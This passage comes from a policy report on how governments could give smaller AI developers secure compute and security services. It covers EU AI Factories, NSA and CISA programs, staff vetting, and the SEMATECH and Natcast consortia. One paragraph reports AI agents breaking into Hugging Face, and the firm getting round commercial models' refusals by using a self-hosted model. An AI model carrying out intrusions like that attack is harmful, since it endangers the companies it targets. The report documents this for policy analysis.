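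A smaller developer doesn't need a cluster as large as Colossus. Based on the earlier estimate of GPT-4's training compute, JUPITER could repeat that run in about four weeks if its chips worked at a third of their theoretical peak. The run would take about 17 million chip-hours, twice what the four competition winners shared and more than 300 times the limit on the EU's fast track. A company could therefore train a large model at one of the larger AI Factories if the operator gave it most of a machine for a month. So far, operators have preferred to spread the time across many users. A secure site for a few developers near the frontier would have to reserve most of its time for them, and its host would have to explain why it had turned others away.

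### What auditors have examined

In May 2024, before the first call for AI Factories, the European Court of Auditors published a review of the EU's AI policy. It found that investment had not kept pace with the world leaders and that the gap with the US had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The court also checks EuroHPC JU's accounts every year, but those checks don't measure whether startups built better models. In the UK, the National Audit Office's 2024 report on AI examined how government departments use it. Neither body appears to have published an audit of the AI Factories or of the UK's AI Research Resource.

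There also seems to be no public evaluation of whether startups that got computing time did better than similar ones that didn't. That comparison matters because Mistral, for example, had raised €105 million before it released its first model, so it could have rented chips and might well have succeeded without Leonardo.

### Whether governments can compete

Some advocates want governments to build AI themselves instead of only lending computers. In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, published *The National Security Case for Public AI*. It proposes publicly owned cloud infrastructure and models, and regulation of private AI companies as public utilities. It argues that the state should not depend on a few suppliers who may disagree with its policy, and gives Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network as an example. It also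 argues that in-house experts would help the government judge what companies try to sell it. Under its proposal, public employees would build and test frontier models, so that people who answer to the public are the first to encounter any dangerous behavior.

Glenn Lockwood rejects most of this in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He has worked on high-end government supercomputing and now works in the AI infrastructure business. His main objection is to the paper's hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff". He replies that AI experts are not affordable by ordinary standards, and he expects them to keep leaving for industry unless the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. He calls training frontier models in parallel with the companies "not tractable, full stop." He also points out that the Energy Department and the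 National Science Foundation have provided national computing for decades by working with contractors.

The record since 2024 mostly supports him on scale. The EU bought the machines for its AI Factories but turned to private consortia when it wanted sites several times larger. No government in these programs has trained a model that competes with the leading companies' best models.

It is less clear whether the government would deliver faster in-house than through contractors. The Vanderbilt paper predicts that it would, but Lockwood disagrees. He blames delays in government supercomputing on the risk of developing first-of-a-kind technology. That explanation fits both Aurora and Isambard-AI. Aurora waited years for a new Intel chip, while Isambard-AI used chips that Nvidia was bringing to market anyway and went from announcement to full operation in less than two years. Even so, the private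 company xAI built the first Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024.

Lockwood's staffing objection is weaker against state-hosted compute than against public AI. A host doesn't need researchers who can design a frontier model, because its tenants bring their own. It needs data center engineers and security specialists, who are also scarce, but governments already employ many people who guard secret networks and can hire cloud companies to run the machines. His argument for partnership also applies to hosting, since companies would have to trust the host with their most valuable property.

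### Security against states

Attackers much weaker than a top intelligence service have already broken into shared research computers. In May 2020 several European supercomputing centers had to shut down machines after break-ins. The machines included ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, and systems at Jülich, where JUPITER now stands. The intruders used login details stolen from university users to move from one center to another, and at some sites they mined cryptocurrency on the computers. They didn't need physical access because researchers at many institutions could log in remotely. Security at these centers has improved since then, but they still depend on remote access for large numbers of outside users.

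No state is publicly known to have stolen an unreleased model from any of these programs. There may have been few to steal. Developers published the best-known models they trained on these machines, and companies with valuable secrets may have stayed away, as they seem to have done at Oak Ridge.

The programs show that startups will apply for free computing time and produce working models with it, but not how many would still apply if they had to vet their staff, work from approved rooms and wait for every code change to pass inspection. The gigafactories could provide the first direct evidence if a winning consortium builds an air-gapped zone and startups can use their public time either there or in the ordinary halls. The number that choose the zone would show how much they value the protection.

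## The record of government security services for private firms

Public AI computers give startups chips but little protection against attacks by states. Other government programs help private firms defend their existing networks but don't provide computing power. Several of these programs are free and have run for years. But agencies set them up for arms suppliers, utilities and other ordinary organizations rather than AI developers, and mostly publish how many firms signed up, not how many thefts the programs prevented.

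### What each service could do for an AI developer

Hosting leaves a developer to pay for protecting its own staff, offices, laptops and code. Shared services can reach all of these.

| Service | How it would work for an AI developer | What it could replace | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | An agency passes on the web addresses, tools and recruiting tricks that foreign spies use | Some of the firm's own research on attackers | Employ someone who can act on a warning quickly |
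| Attack testing | A government team tries to break in and reports how it did so | Hired testers | Fix what the testers find |
| Staff vetting | An agency checks employees against files that private firms cannot see | Some private investigations | Decide whom to hire, and watch staff afterwards |
| Scanning | An agency's software looks for known flaws in machines that face the internet | Routine checks | Install the fixes |
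| Incident response | Government specialists help trace a break-in and close it | Part of a standby team | Cancel access keys, halt training, return to a clean copy of the model |

Threat intelligence and vetting depend on secret government files, but a developer can hire private companies for most other security services. Attack testing is a partial exception. Gekker and colleagues point out that government agencies have offensive skills that private testers lack, but that any partnership must protect the agencies' tools. A government team that used its best methods on a startup would risk exposing them, so it would probably hold them back.

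A smaller firm may need the most help after a break-in. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked the company's requests for help in analyzing the attack, so its team finished the analysis with a Chinese model it could run on its own servers. Government responders with unrestricted access to a leading model could have helped with that analysis.

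### Free help for defense suppliers

The National Security Agency opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020. The center offers free services to any company, including subcontractors, that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information.

Its best-known service is a filter that checks each web address a computer tries to reach against lists of addresses that attackers use, and blocks the connection if the address is listed. This can stop a fake login page from loading or cut malware off from the person controlling it. An attacker who sets up a new address can get through until someone lists it. For an AI developer, the filter would protect laptops and offices, but it wouldn't help air-gapped systems, which aren't connected to the internet.

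NSA also looks for weaknesses in suppliers' internet-facing systems and runs automated attack tests. More than 1,000 partners had signed up by May 2024, according to NSA (2024). The defense industry has roughly 200,000 companies, so the free service had reached around half a percent of them after about four years. Eligible firms may not know about the services, or may not want an intelligence agency involved in their networks.

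The only public results are counts of activity, which do not show how many of the firms avoided a theft. NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024) lists 4 billion blocked connections and more than 30,000 serious vulnerabilities found. About 140 million of the blocks, or 3.5 percent, came from NSA's own information, so commercial lists of bad addresses apparently accounted for most of the blocks. NSA's share may still have been the most important if it included attacks by foreign intelligence services that commercial companies had missed.

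The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center runs a similar free program for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. ExecutiveGov reports that up to 95 percent of the program's threat data is not available from commercial sources, though that figure doesn't measure how useful the data is. The program briefly stopped admitting new contractors.

These services save their users little money. If a commercial web filter costs $3 per employee a month, a developer with 200 staff would save $7,200 a year, a tiny fraction of the $150 million residual cost in the earlier example. A developer would benefit from the intelligence the services provide, and the cheapest way to get it today is to win a small defense subcontract.

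Joining carries only light obligations. Participation is voluntary and each partner signs a non-disclosure agreement, according to an NSA staff member quoted by ClearanceJobs. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* says partners need not report break-ins to the center. Defense contracts, however, usually require them to report to the Pentagon. AI developers who fear that a disclosed breach would scare off investors might accept similar terms.

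### Scanning for smaller organizations

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defense agency, scans the internet-facing machines of governments and critical infrastructure operators for free. By the end of August 2024, 7,791 infrastructure organizations had enrolled, almost double the number two years earlier. Over those two years, the enrolled organizations cut their average time to fix a flaw from 60 days to 30, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

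Other figures are mixed. CISA advertises a typical 40 percent reduction in risk and exposure within a year (*Cyber Hygiene Services*). An earlier analysis of about 3,500 organizations found almost 20 percent fewer flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, but a reduction of 1 percent or less in exposed services such as remote desktop access (Security Boulevard's *CISA Cites Modest Progress in Reducing CVEs*, 2023). CISA called overall progress toward its security goals "a moderate impact" (CyberScoop's *CISA report touts cyber hygiene enrollment surge for critical infrastructure orgs*).

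None of these comparisons includes a control group. An organization that volunteers for scanning may already have decided to fix its machines, and firms outside the program may also have improved. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* notes that the agency's data cover only enrolled organizations. The agency measured exposed flaws, not break-ins. Thirty days is also still a long time to leave open a flaw that criminals are using.

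Scanning would help a small AI developer against amateurs and ordinary criminals, the attackers at SL1 and SL2. It does little against an intelligence service, which can use flaws nobody else knows about. It also would not have caught the flaw behind the LastPass breach, because that flaw was on an employee's home computer.

Attack testing reaches far fewer organizations than scanning because it needs skilled people. In fiscal year 2023, CISA and the Coast Guard carried out 143 in-depth assessments, which include simulated attacks. That is roughly one for every 50 organizations that CISA was scanning a year later. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and a developer that relied on the agency instead of building its own team could lose that help in the next budget cut.

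The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a free service called Early Warning that any British organization can join. It alerts members when the centre's information sources show signs of an attack on their networks. More than 10,000 organizations had joined by 2025, but there is no public measurement of the service's effect.

The centre also backs Cyber Essentials, a certificate for firms that have five basic protections, such as prompt software updates. British officials cite insurance data showing 92 percent fewer claims from organizations with these protections. Careful firms are more likely to apply, so the certificate probably causes only part of the difference. The centre has paid for experts to help small firms in sensitive fields, including AI development, get certified. This help is one of the few state security services aimed at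 small AI firms, but it covers only the five basic protections.

In Britain, major financial firms instead hire approved private testers to imitate real attackers on their live systems. Regulators oversee this work under a Bank of England program called CBEST, which began in 2014. This avoids the shortage of government testers, but each firm pays for its own test. The equivalent for AI would be the specification for elite attack testing that Gekker and colleagues' panel ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

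Government responders have to choose whom to help. In the year to August 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 429 incidents and classed 204 as nationally significant. A theft of model weights from a startup near the frontier would probably qualify, but the startup would have to detect it first.

### Vetting staff who handle no state secrets

Governments already screen some private employees who never see classified files. The clearest American example is the identity card for port workers, which more than 2 million people hold. The Transportation Security Administration checks each applicant's criminal record, immigration status and possible links to terrorism. The card costs about $125 and lasts five years. In 2011, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office used fraudulent documents to get genuine cards and entered ports. A cheap check at that scale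 deters some applicants but would not stop a trained spy.

The US government charges its own agencies roughly $5,000 for a Top Secret background investigation, so vetting a developer's 200 staff at that rate would cost about $1 million. That is small compared with the other residual costs, which suggests that speed and legal authority are greater obstacles than price.

Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to extend vetting to AI labs. The government could give researchers in sensitive jobs full clearances, or it could run selected checks, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Selected checks would suit smaller developers better, because they could have a foreign researcher checked without having to employ only cleared citizens. But the checks would also give officials influence over whom a private company hires, and someone they wrongly flagged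 might never learn why.

An investigation is also a weak predictor of what an employee will do later. Gekker and colleagues cite the case of a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. He already worked there when he stole them, so Google needed to monitor access as well as screen applicants.

| Program | Who can use it | Price | Enrollment | Measured effect |
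|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA services | Firms with defense contracts or non-public defense information | Free | Over 1,000 by May 2024 | Activity counts only |
| CISA scanning | Governments and critical infrastructure | Free | 7,791 infrastructure organizations in August 2024 | Fix times halved; no control group |
| UK Early Warning | Any UK organization | Free | More than 10,000 by 2025 | None public |
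| UK Cyber Essentials | Any organization | A few hundred pounds for a small firm | Tens of thousands of certificates a year | 92 percent fewer insurance claims; no adjustment for who applies |
| US port worker card | Workers who need access to ports | About $125 for five years | More than 2 million people | Undercover testers got through |

### What AI developers had by the end of 2026

Congress wrote NSA's existing AI Security Center into law in the intelligence act for 2025. A year later, Section 6601 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), ordered NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft by hostile states. The agency must identify weaknesses in AI systems and their supply chains, and strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them.

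Public guidance helps small developers most relative to their size, because they can use it without paying for the research. But the law lets NSA's director publish the guidance in classified form, which a startup without clearances could not read, and decide which companies receive it. The director also "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies and provide computing resources for the work, but no developer has a right to either. According to SC Media, a separate Senate bill would require NSA to work closely with "major AI developers". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee approved in May, includes sections on sharing AI intelligence and on new functions for the center.

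In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). That month he also signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and distribute patches. A small developer benefits when software it uses is patched, even if it doesn't take part in the clearinghouse.

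The order also created a process for agencies to review powerful models. NSA's director uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order requires protections for the model while the government has access to it but does not offer developers help in securing their own systems, so the process is closer to government testing of unreleased models than to a security service.

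According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), officials finished the framework by August 1 but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. They briefed only a handful of companies and told them the framework would not be published (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from those talks. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

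The exclusion may do little harm to smaller developers for now. According to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the reviews would cover only top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones. However, the order's test is based on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size, so a startup with a model unusually good at hacking could be covered without knowing the threshold or what the government would expect of it.

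The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its functions include coordinating investigations and prosecutions, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance. The FBI and the Antitrust Division have representatives on the task force.

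Prosecution may deter some thieves, and the task force could help small victims find the right office. But foreign spies are often beyond the reach of American courts, and the task force does not vet staff, test networks or respond to break-ins. It also plans to press companies to keep internal safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. A startup with weak security might hesitate to report a theft to an office that could then examine the startup's own conduct.

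At the end of 2026, a smaller AI developer in the United States could get free scanning if CISA accepted it as part of critical infrastructure, and help from the NSA if it had defense work. Developers that met neither condition had mainly public guidance and general police protection. Nobody has published a list of the AI companies that receive classified briefings, so some small ones may get more help than is publicly known. The known meetings about frontier models have involved the largest firms.

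### Pooling by industry

Developers could also share some security costs. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies do this through information sharing and analysis centers, which members usually fund through fees. When one member reports an attack, the center's analysts remove identifying details and warn the others. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI center of this kind. Gekker and colleagues, writing in 2026, still see a need to create a dedicated organization. They credit the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, with some coordination among leading companies but find gaps in participation and in detailed security work.

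Small developers could pool more than warnings. Suppose $60 million of the small developer's $150 million residual cost pays for monitoring, attack testing and a response team. If five developers shared one such operation, each would pay $12 million, and the small developer's security cost in the free hosted site would fall from 20 percent of its compute spending to about 15 percent, still nearly twice the large developer's share. But the same outside analysts would have to watch all five developers' laptops and code, which rivals may not accept.

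Members of an information-sharing pool made up only of small developers would learn of fewer attacks than members of one that includes the leading developers, who probably attract the most capable spies. But the leaders would learn less from a startup than the startup would learn from them, so they have little reason to admit one. Governments could change this by giving the pool intelligence only if it accepts smaller developers and bases their fees on their size.

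Some cooperation raises antitrust questions, because competitors who meet to discuss security could also discuss prices or agree to slow down. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange technical signs of an attack, or help each other respond, for security purposes. Congress let the act lapse in the fall of 2025 and revived it only temporarily.

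The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading labs are asking Congress for a broader antitrust safe harbor so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation, the training of a smaller model to copy a stronger one's answers. Distillers can look like ordinary paying customers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not cover conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so labs cannot be sure that sharing information about suspected distillers is legal.

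Such a safe harbor could both help and hurt smaller developers. They could join a threat-sharing group without hiring antitrust lawyers. But many buy access to the leading labs' models, for example to help write code, and if those labs shared a list of suspected distillers, one mistaken entry could cut a startup off from all of them. The labs could also agree on security standards that only large companies can afford, then ask cloud providers to require them.

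The Manhattan Institute proposes that labs release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for using the safe harbor. Startups would get better free models to build on, but those that sell their own models would face more free competition. The proposal would not give startups a place in the labs' threat-sharing group. Requiring labs that use the safe harbor to admit other developers to that group, with fees scaled to size, would do more for smaller firms' security.

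## What studies and audits found about SEMATECH and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

American chip makers tried pooling on a much larger scale in 1987, when a group of them and the federal government set up a consortium called SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. Chip manufacturing, like a hardened data center, has high fixed costs, because a company must work out how to make each new generation of chips before it can sell any. SEMATECH's purpose was to share part of that cost. It is the best-measured case of shared infrastructure in an industry with high fixed costs, although *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) counted only three studies of it "with any claim to rigor".

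### How SEMATECH worked

Japanese companies took a growing share of the world chip market in the early 1980s, and a Defense Department advisory board warned in 1987 that this might threaten national security. The department agreed to pay about half of the roughly $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 companies that included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. SEMATECH could not design or sell chips, and members remained free to do their own research.

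Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that each SEMATECH member paid 1 percent of its chip sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The table shows what this would cost companies of different sizes if each spent 10 percent of its sales on research, roughly what members spent.

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Share of sales | Share of research budget |
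|---|---|---|---|
| $20M | $1M | 5% | 50% |
| $100M | $1M | 1% | 10% |
| $1,500M | $15M | 1% | 10% |
| $5,000M | $15M | 0.3% | 3% |

SEMATECH had to require some payment, because otherwise each member would have paid almost nothing and relied on the others. A flat 1 percent fee would have met that need without the $1 million minimum that hurt small firms. The cap on fees presumably helped keep the largest companies in.

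Members of a secure AI site would face the same choice. In the earlier example, a $40 billion developer joined five small ones, and charging by compute used cut each small tenant's total security cost to about 22 percent of its compute spending. If the large developer would pay no more than an equal share of the site's cost, that figure would be about 37 percent. Large members can therefore make sharing much cheaper for small ones, but only if they agree to pay more than an equal share.

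### Why the work moved to equipment suppliers

SEMATECH's members originally meant to develop the next generation of manufacturing technology together. The case study *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) found that this was hard and that the program shifted its focus to generic technology and chip-making equipment suppliers. The usual explanation is that the members were rivals and did not share their most valuable manufacturing methods. They could all use a better etching machine without telling one another how they set it up.

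SEMATECH spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, but by 1991 they received about $130 million of its $233 million budget. Its spending on equipment for its own production line fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. A National Science Foundation grant summary on the website Grantome describes the work as mainly one- to three-year projects supporting suppliers, and says that SEMATECH is therefore not an example of long-term research among competitors.

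The case study can be used to explain why the program changed, but not to measure what the change was worth to members. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing advanced manufacturing processes and was giving cash grants to equipment companies. They had some reason to resent paying for this, since other chip makers could eventually buy the improved machines without paying dues.

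Competing AI developers would probably pool the same kinds of things that chip makers did. They could share methods for inspecting chips, tools for screening training data, and the cost of persuading a vendor to build better memory isolation. If a government funded such work at the vendors, small developers would benefit even without joining a consortium, provided the vendors could sell to everyone.

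At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and SEMATECH licensed its own research only to members for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly. SEMATECH suspended the sales ban in late 1991 and dropped the exclusive licenses too, but members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

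### The smaller firms' complaint

T.J. Rodgers, who ran the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club" of large companies that for too long did not share technology with smaller ones, according to MIT Technology Review (2011). Executives at Cypress and other small firms also said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin. Irwin and Klenow add that a small member might have had little influence over the research agenda.

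The part of this complaint about lending engineers applies most directly to secure compute. A company with thousands of engineers can easily spare ten, while a small one might lose the people its next product depends on. An AI startup would face a similar problem if a host expected the startup's few researchers to live near a remote site and work under its rules.

SEMATECH's defenders replied that the benefits spread well beyond its members. William Spencer, its chairman, and the economist Peter Grindley argued in 1993 that all US companies benefited from the equipment that came out of its programs. John Horrigan's 1996 doctoral thesis, as described by Flamm and Wang, offers a little independent support. Horrigan studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results and found some evidence that non-members gained as well. The defenders' argument is more convincing for the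 years after 1991 than for the period when suppliers could not sell to non-members.

Horrigan's main finding was that the announcements raised the value of members that both made chips and built computers or other systems from them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but did little for companies that mainly made chips, including Intel and Texas Instruments. Share prices reflect only what investors expected at the time, but this suggests that membership was worth more to firms with many uses for the research results.

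### Whether members saved money

Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. If it committed them to projects whose benefits leak to competitors, total spending should have risen, by at most $100 million a year. If it spared its 14 members from each paying for the same work, spending should have fallen. They compared the research spending of 71 companies, including six SEMATECH members, between 1970 and 1993. They adjusted for each company's usual spending, its spending in the previous year, its age and industry conditions that year.

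They concluded that membership cut research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. At 1.4 percent, near the middle of that range, the members together saved about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of all research spending by the companies in the sample. This figure already counts the dues as research spending.

Their model shows how members could save this much even if the shared research was not especially useful to any one of them. With 14 equal members and a government that matches their payments, each dollar that a member pays comes with $28 of research. If a dollar of shared research replaces θ dollars of the member's own, then

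**net saving per dollar of dues = 28 × θ − 1**

Members paid 1 percent of sales in dues and saved a net 1.4 percent, which implies that each dollar of SEMATECH research replaced about 9 cents of a member's own research (θ ≈ 0.09). Each dollar of dues gave a member access to $28 of SEMATECH research, which replaced $2.40 of its own. Without the government's half of the funding, each dollar of dues would have replaced about $1.20, so joining would still have saved members money, but not much. Irwin and Klenow suggest that θ may have been higher for large companies, which had more control over the research, and low for the companies that left.

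The comparison between members and non-members has a serious weakness because companies chose whether to join. A company that already planned to cut its research budget may have found SEMATECH especially attractive. Adjusting for each company's usual spending removes permanent differences between the two groups, but not the effect of a change in plans that coincided with joining. Irwin and Klenow tried to address this by using company size to predict membership, but size was not a strong enough predictor.

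The comparison also shows only how members' research spending changed relative to non-members'. Members' average spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales after 1988, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. If non-members were spending more to keep up with SEMATECH, the comparison would show a saving for members that never happened.

Irwin and Klenow found higher profits among SEMATECH members, but no clear effect on investment or productivity. They warned against crediting SEMATECH with the American chip industry's recovery, because the recovery coincided with a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

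### What a second look found

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The paper had printed two sets of estimates under each other's headings. It also reported one estimate as a cut of 1.04 percent of sales when it should have been 0.01 percent. Of the 71 companies, 12 were not directly involved in making or designing chips, and only 11 made a broad range of chips, as all six members did.

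The corrected estimate of almost zero came from a calculation that weighted all companies equally. When Flamm and Wang repeated the calculation that gave more weight to companies with more assets, they got the same 1.53 percent cut as the original paper. One would expect this difference if SEMATECH mainly served its large members, but that reading needs caution because the sample contained only six members and small companies' accounts vary more from year to year.

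They then added 46 companies and five more years of data. The estimates were still imprecise and varied with the companies and years included. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this cannot settle whether the subsidy was justified.

The two pairs of economists disagree about that subsidy. Irwin and Klenow argue that companies have every reason to pool their research without public money if pooling makes it cheaper. In a shorter article, *Sematech* (1996), they explain that the case for subsidies is better when knowledge leaks to other companies. Flamm and Wang reply that shared work can make further projects worthwhile. In their example, two companies must each complete three preliminary projects before they can begin a product. Neither would start alone, but both might if they split the costs of the preliminary projects. Flamm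 and Wang also point out that savings would attract new companies, an effect that also matters for AI developers.

Secure compute is closer to Flamm and Wang's example. A startup that could not protect a model against state attackers might decide not to train it, and shared security could change that decision. But the argument that companies will pool by themselves also has some force, because five small developers that could save money by sharing a site could form their own consortium. Supporters of a government host need to explain what prevents this. Access to intelligence and the need to build before tenants have signed up are better explanations than the savings alone.

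### Returns, surveys and the test of withdrawing the subsidy

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan asked SEMATECH's members what they had gained and estimated their rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. They counted benefits as zero when a company could not put a number on them, so they thought their estimates were probably too low. Flamm and Wang are wary of the numbers that companies did supply, because members had never consistently tracked what SEMATECH was worth to them. Such a survey can show whether members thought they were getting their money's worth, but it doesn't cover companies that stayed out. Link and Finan, in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, noted a "conspicuous absence" of detailed case studies of what members of research ventures gain.

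Intel believed that it saved $200 million to $300 million through better production in return for about $17 million a year. Many years later, a SEMATECH strategist claimed that members earned a 540 percent annual return, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. He was promoting the model to other industries, so his figure deserves little weight. Intel's figure is more plausible, but Intel was one of the largest chip makers and could apply each improvement to a very large output.

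GAO surveyed executives of member companies in 1991 and found that most were generally satisfied. They particularly valued help with testing equipment, designing factories and reducing defects. A year later GAO concluded that a consortium like SEMATECH could strengthen an industry's technology while the government protected its interest in good management. These audits are more useful for judging whether SEMATECH spent public money properly than whether it treated small companies fairly, because Cypress and the other critics were not members and so were not surveyed.

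The members' response to the end of the subsidy is better evidence of SEMATECH's value. SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up its federal funding, which stopped in 1996. Its members kept paying and contributed more than before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the one certain finding about SEMATECH, since companies would not have kept buying something they thought was worthless. But it is evidence only about the companies that remained, which were mostly large.

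### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

Congress returned to the idea in the defense act for fiscal 2021, which ordered the Commerce Department to create a National Semiconductor Technology Center. The act required a consortium of companies and federal agencies, and an investment fund for start-ups. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for the center and related research. In a Commerce Department report that year, companies and other interested parties said start-ups struggled to raise money for research and the industry needed more places to work together.

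GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the department then gave $7.4 billion to Natcast, a new nonprofit organization, to run the center. Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members, compared with SEMATECH's 14. Paying members would be able to use its equipment, join research projects and apply for funding.

Natcast planned three main facilities:

- A site in New York for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on modern chips. The machines cost well over $100 million each, so few companies can buy one for research.
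- A prototyping plant in Arizona, where members could develop and test new materials and devices before full-scale production.
- A design center, which would also have helped members get access to secure cloud services.

The National Semiconductor Technology Center was much better suited to small companies than SEMATECH's early program. A start-up with an idea for a new device needs a few test runs on expensive machines, which the center's prototyping plant would have offered. But members barely got to use anything the center planned to offer.

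In August 2025, seven months after the last award agreement, the Commerce Department told Natcast that the award was void. The Justice Department had concluded that the previous administration had broken a law that forbids agencies from setting up corporations to do an agency's work without specific permission from Congress. Its lawyers had earlier advised that Natcast complied with that law, but later decided their reasoning was wrong. Natcast dismissed all its employees and closed in September. The Commerce Department recovered most of the money, but $64.1 million had already been spent on costs such as leases. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were also lost because of the change.

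The government did not need a legal defect to withdraw from other programs. The department had awarded $285 million to a research institute that worked on digital models of chip factories and had more than 100 member companies and universities. It ended that award in December 2025 "for convenience", which a standard clause in federal agreements allows, and officials told GAO that the institute did not fit the administration's priorities. A company with an award for advanced chip packaging kept meeting its targets from May 2025 to February 2026 without being paid for them, and then stopped work.

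### Where the center stood at the end of 2026

The Commerce Department published a new charter for the center in April 2026 and now plans to run it directly. In May, officials told GAO that they had not yet contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which the law requires to take part. GAO recommended that the department write a detailed plan and timeline within a year, and the department agreed. No shared facility for members appears to have opened by the end of 2026.

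The department has instead put its research money into individual companies. In July it signed letters of intent to give seven of them $874 million in return for a minority stake, according to the Department of Commerce. GlobalFoundries, a large manufacturer, would receive up to $300 million, but the list also includes young companies such as Extropic, which would receive up to $75 million. In October the department announced final awards of up to $389 million to four companies for work on power chips and their materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards to 4 firms* (2026).

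Small companies can therefore still get help, and some may prefer cash to time on shared equipment. But an award to one company does not lower other companies' fixed costs, and a start-up may have to give the government shares, royalties or licenses to its technology. Shared prototyping continues mainly in a separate Defense Department program. Two of the program's regional hubs, led by the University of Southern California and Stanford University, agreed in November 2026 to merge and serve start-ups alongside defense contractors and other companies, according to Semiconductor Today's *California DREAMS and Pacific Northwest AI Hub unite*.

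### When the public money stops

SEMATECH survived the end of its subsidy, but Natcast did not. SEMATECH's members had paid half of the costs from the beginning and had about two years to prepare. Natcast depended on a single federal award and learned by letter that the award was ending. A host that collects substantial fees from its tenants is more likely to outlast a change of government, but the fees also keep small developers out.

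In the earlier cost example, if the government stopped paying for the site and five tenants had to split the bill, a small tenant's security cost would double from 20 to 40 percent of its compute spending. If two tenants then left, the other three would each pay 53 percent, and more might leave. If the tenants had paid half of the site's cost from the beginning, their security cost would have risen only from 30 to 40 percent.

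An AI developer using a secure site would also have more to lose than Natcast's members did. Most of those members had not yet started to use the center, so they lost an opportunity. The developer would have its weights, its code and perhaps a half-finished training run inside the building. If the site closed, the developer would have to find a similarly secure one, which might not exist, or accept weaker protection for a model that spies already knew about.

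A contract could reduce these risks. SEMATECH required members to give two years' notice before leaving, and a state host could owe its tenants the same notice. The host could also set aside money to move the weights and guarantee that tenants can finish runs already under way. The government would have to fund these commitments in advance, since a promise that depends on the next budget would give little protection. Congress would also need to authorize the operator clearly to avoid the legal problem that brought down Natcast. Nevo's plan for a state-owned SL5 site includes a study of the necessary legal powers, which looks more important since 2025.

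### Sharing research and guarding secrets

SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share their methods, which suggests that AI developers would resist any arrangement that let rivals, or staff on loan from rivals, see how they work. It is not evidence that developers would refuse to rent space in the same building, because tenants of a secure AI site would not have to tell one another anything. They would, however, have to trust the host with their most valuable property, whereas members of chip consortia shared research but kept their most valuable secrets in their own factories.

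Several executives told GAO that technology passed between companies most easily when people worked together in person, and SEMATECH's members valued this contact. Algorithmic insights would leak between tenants of a secure site in the same way, so a host would have to prevent such contact.

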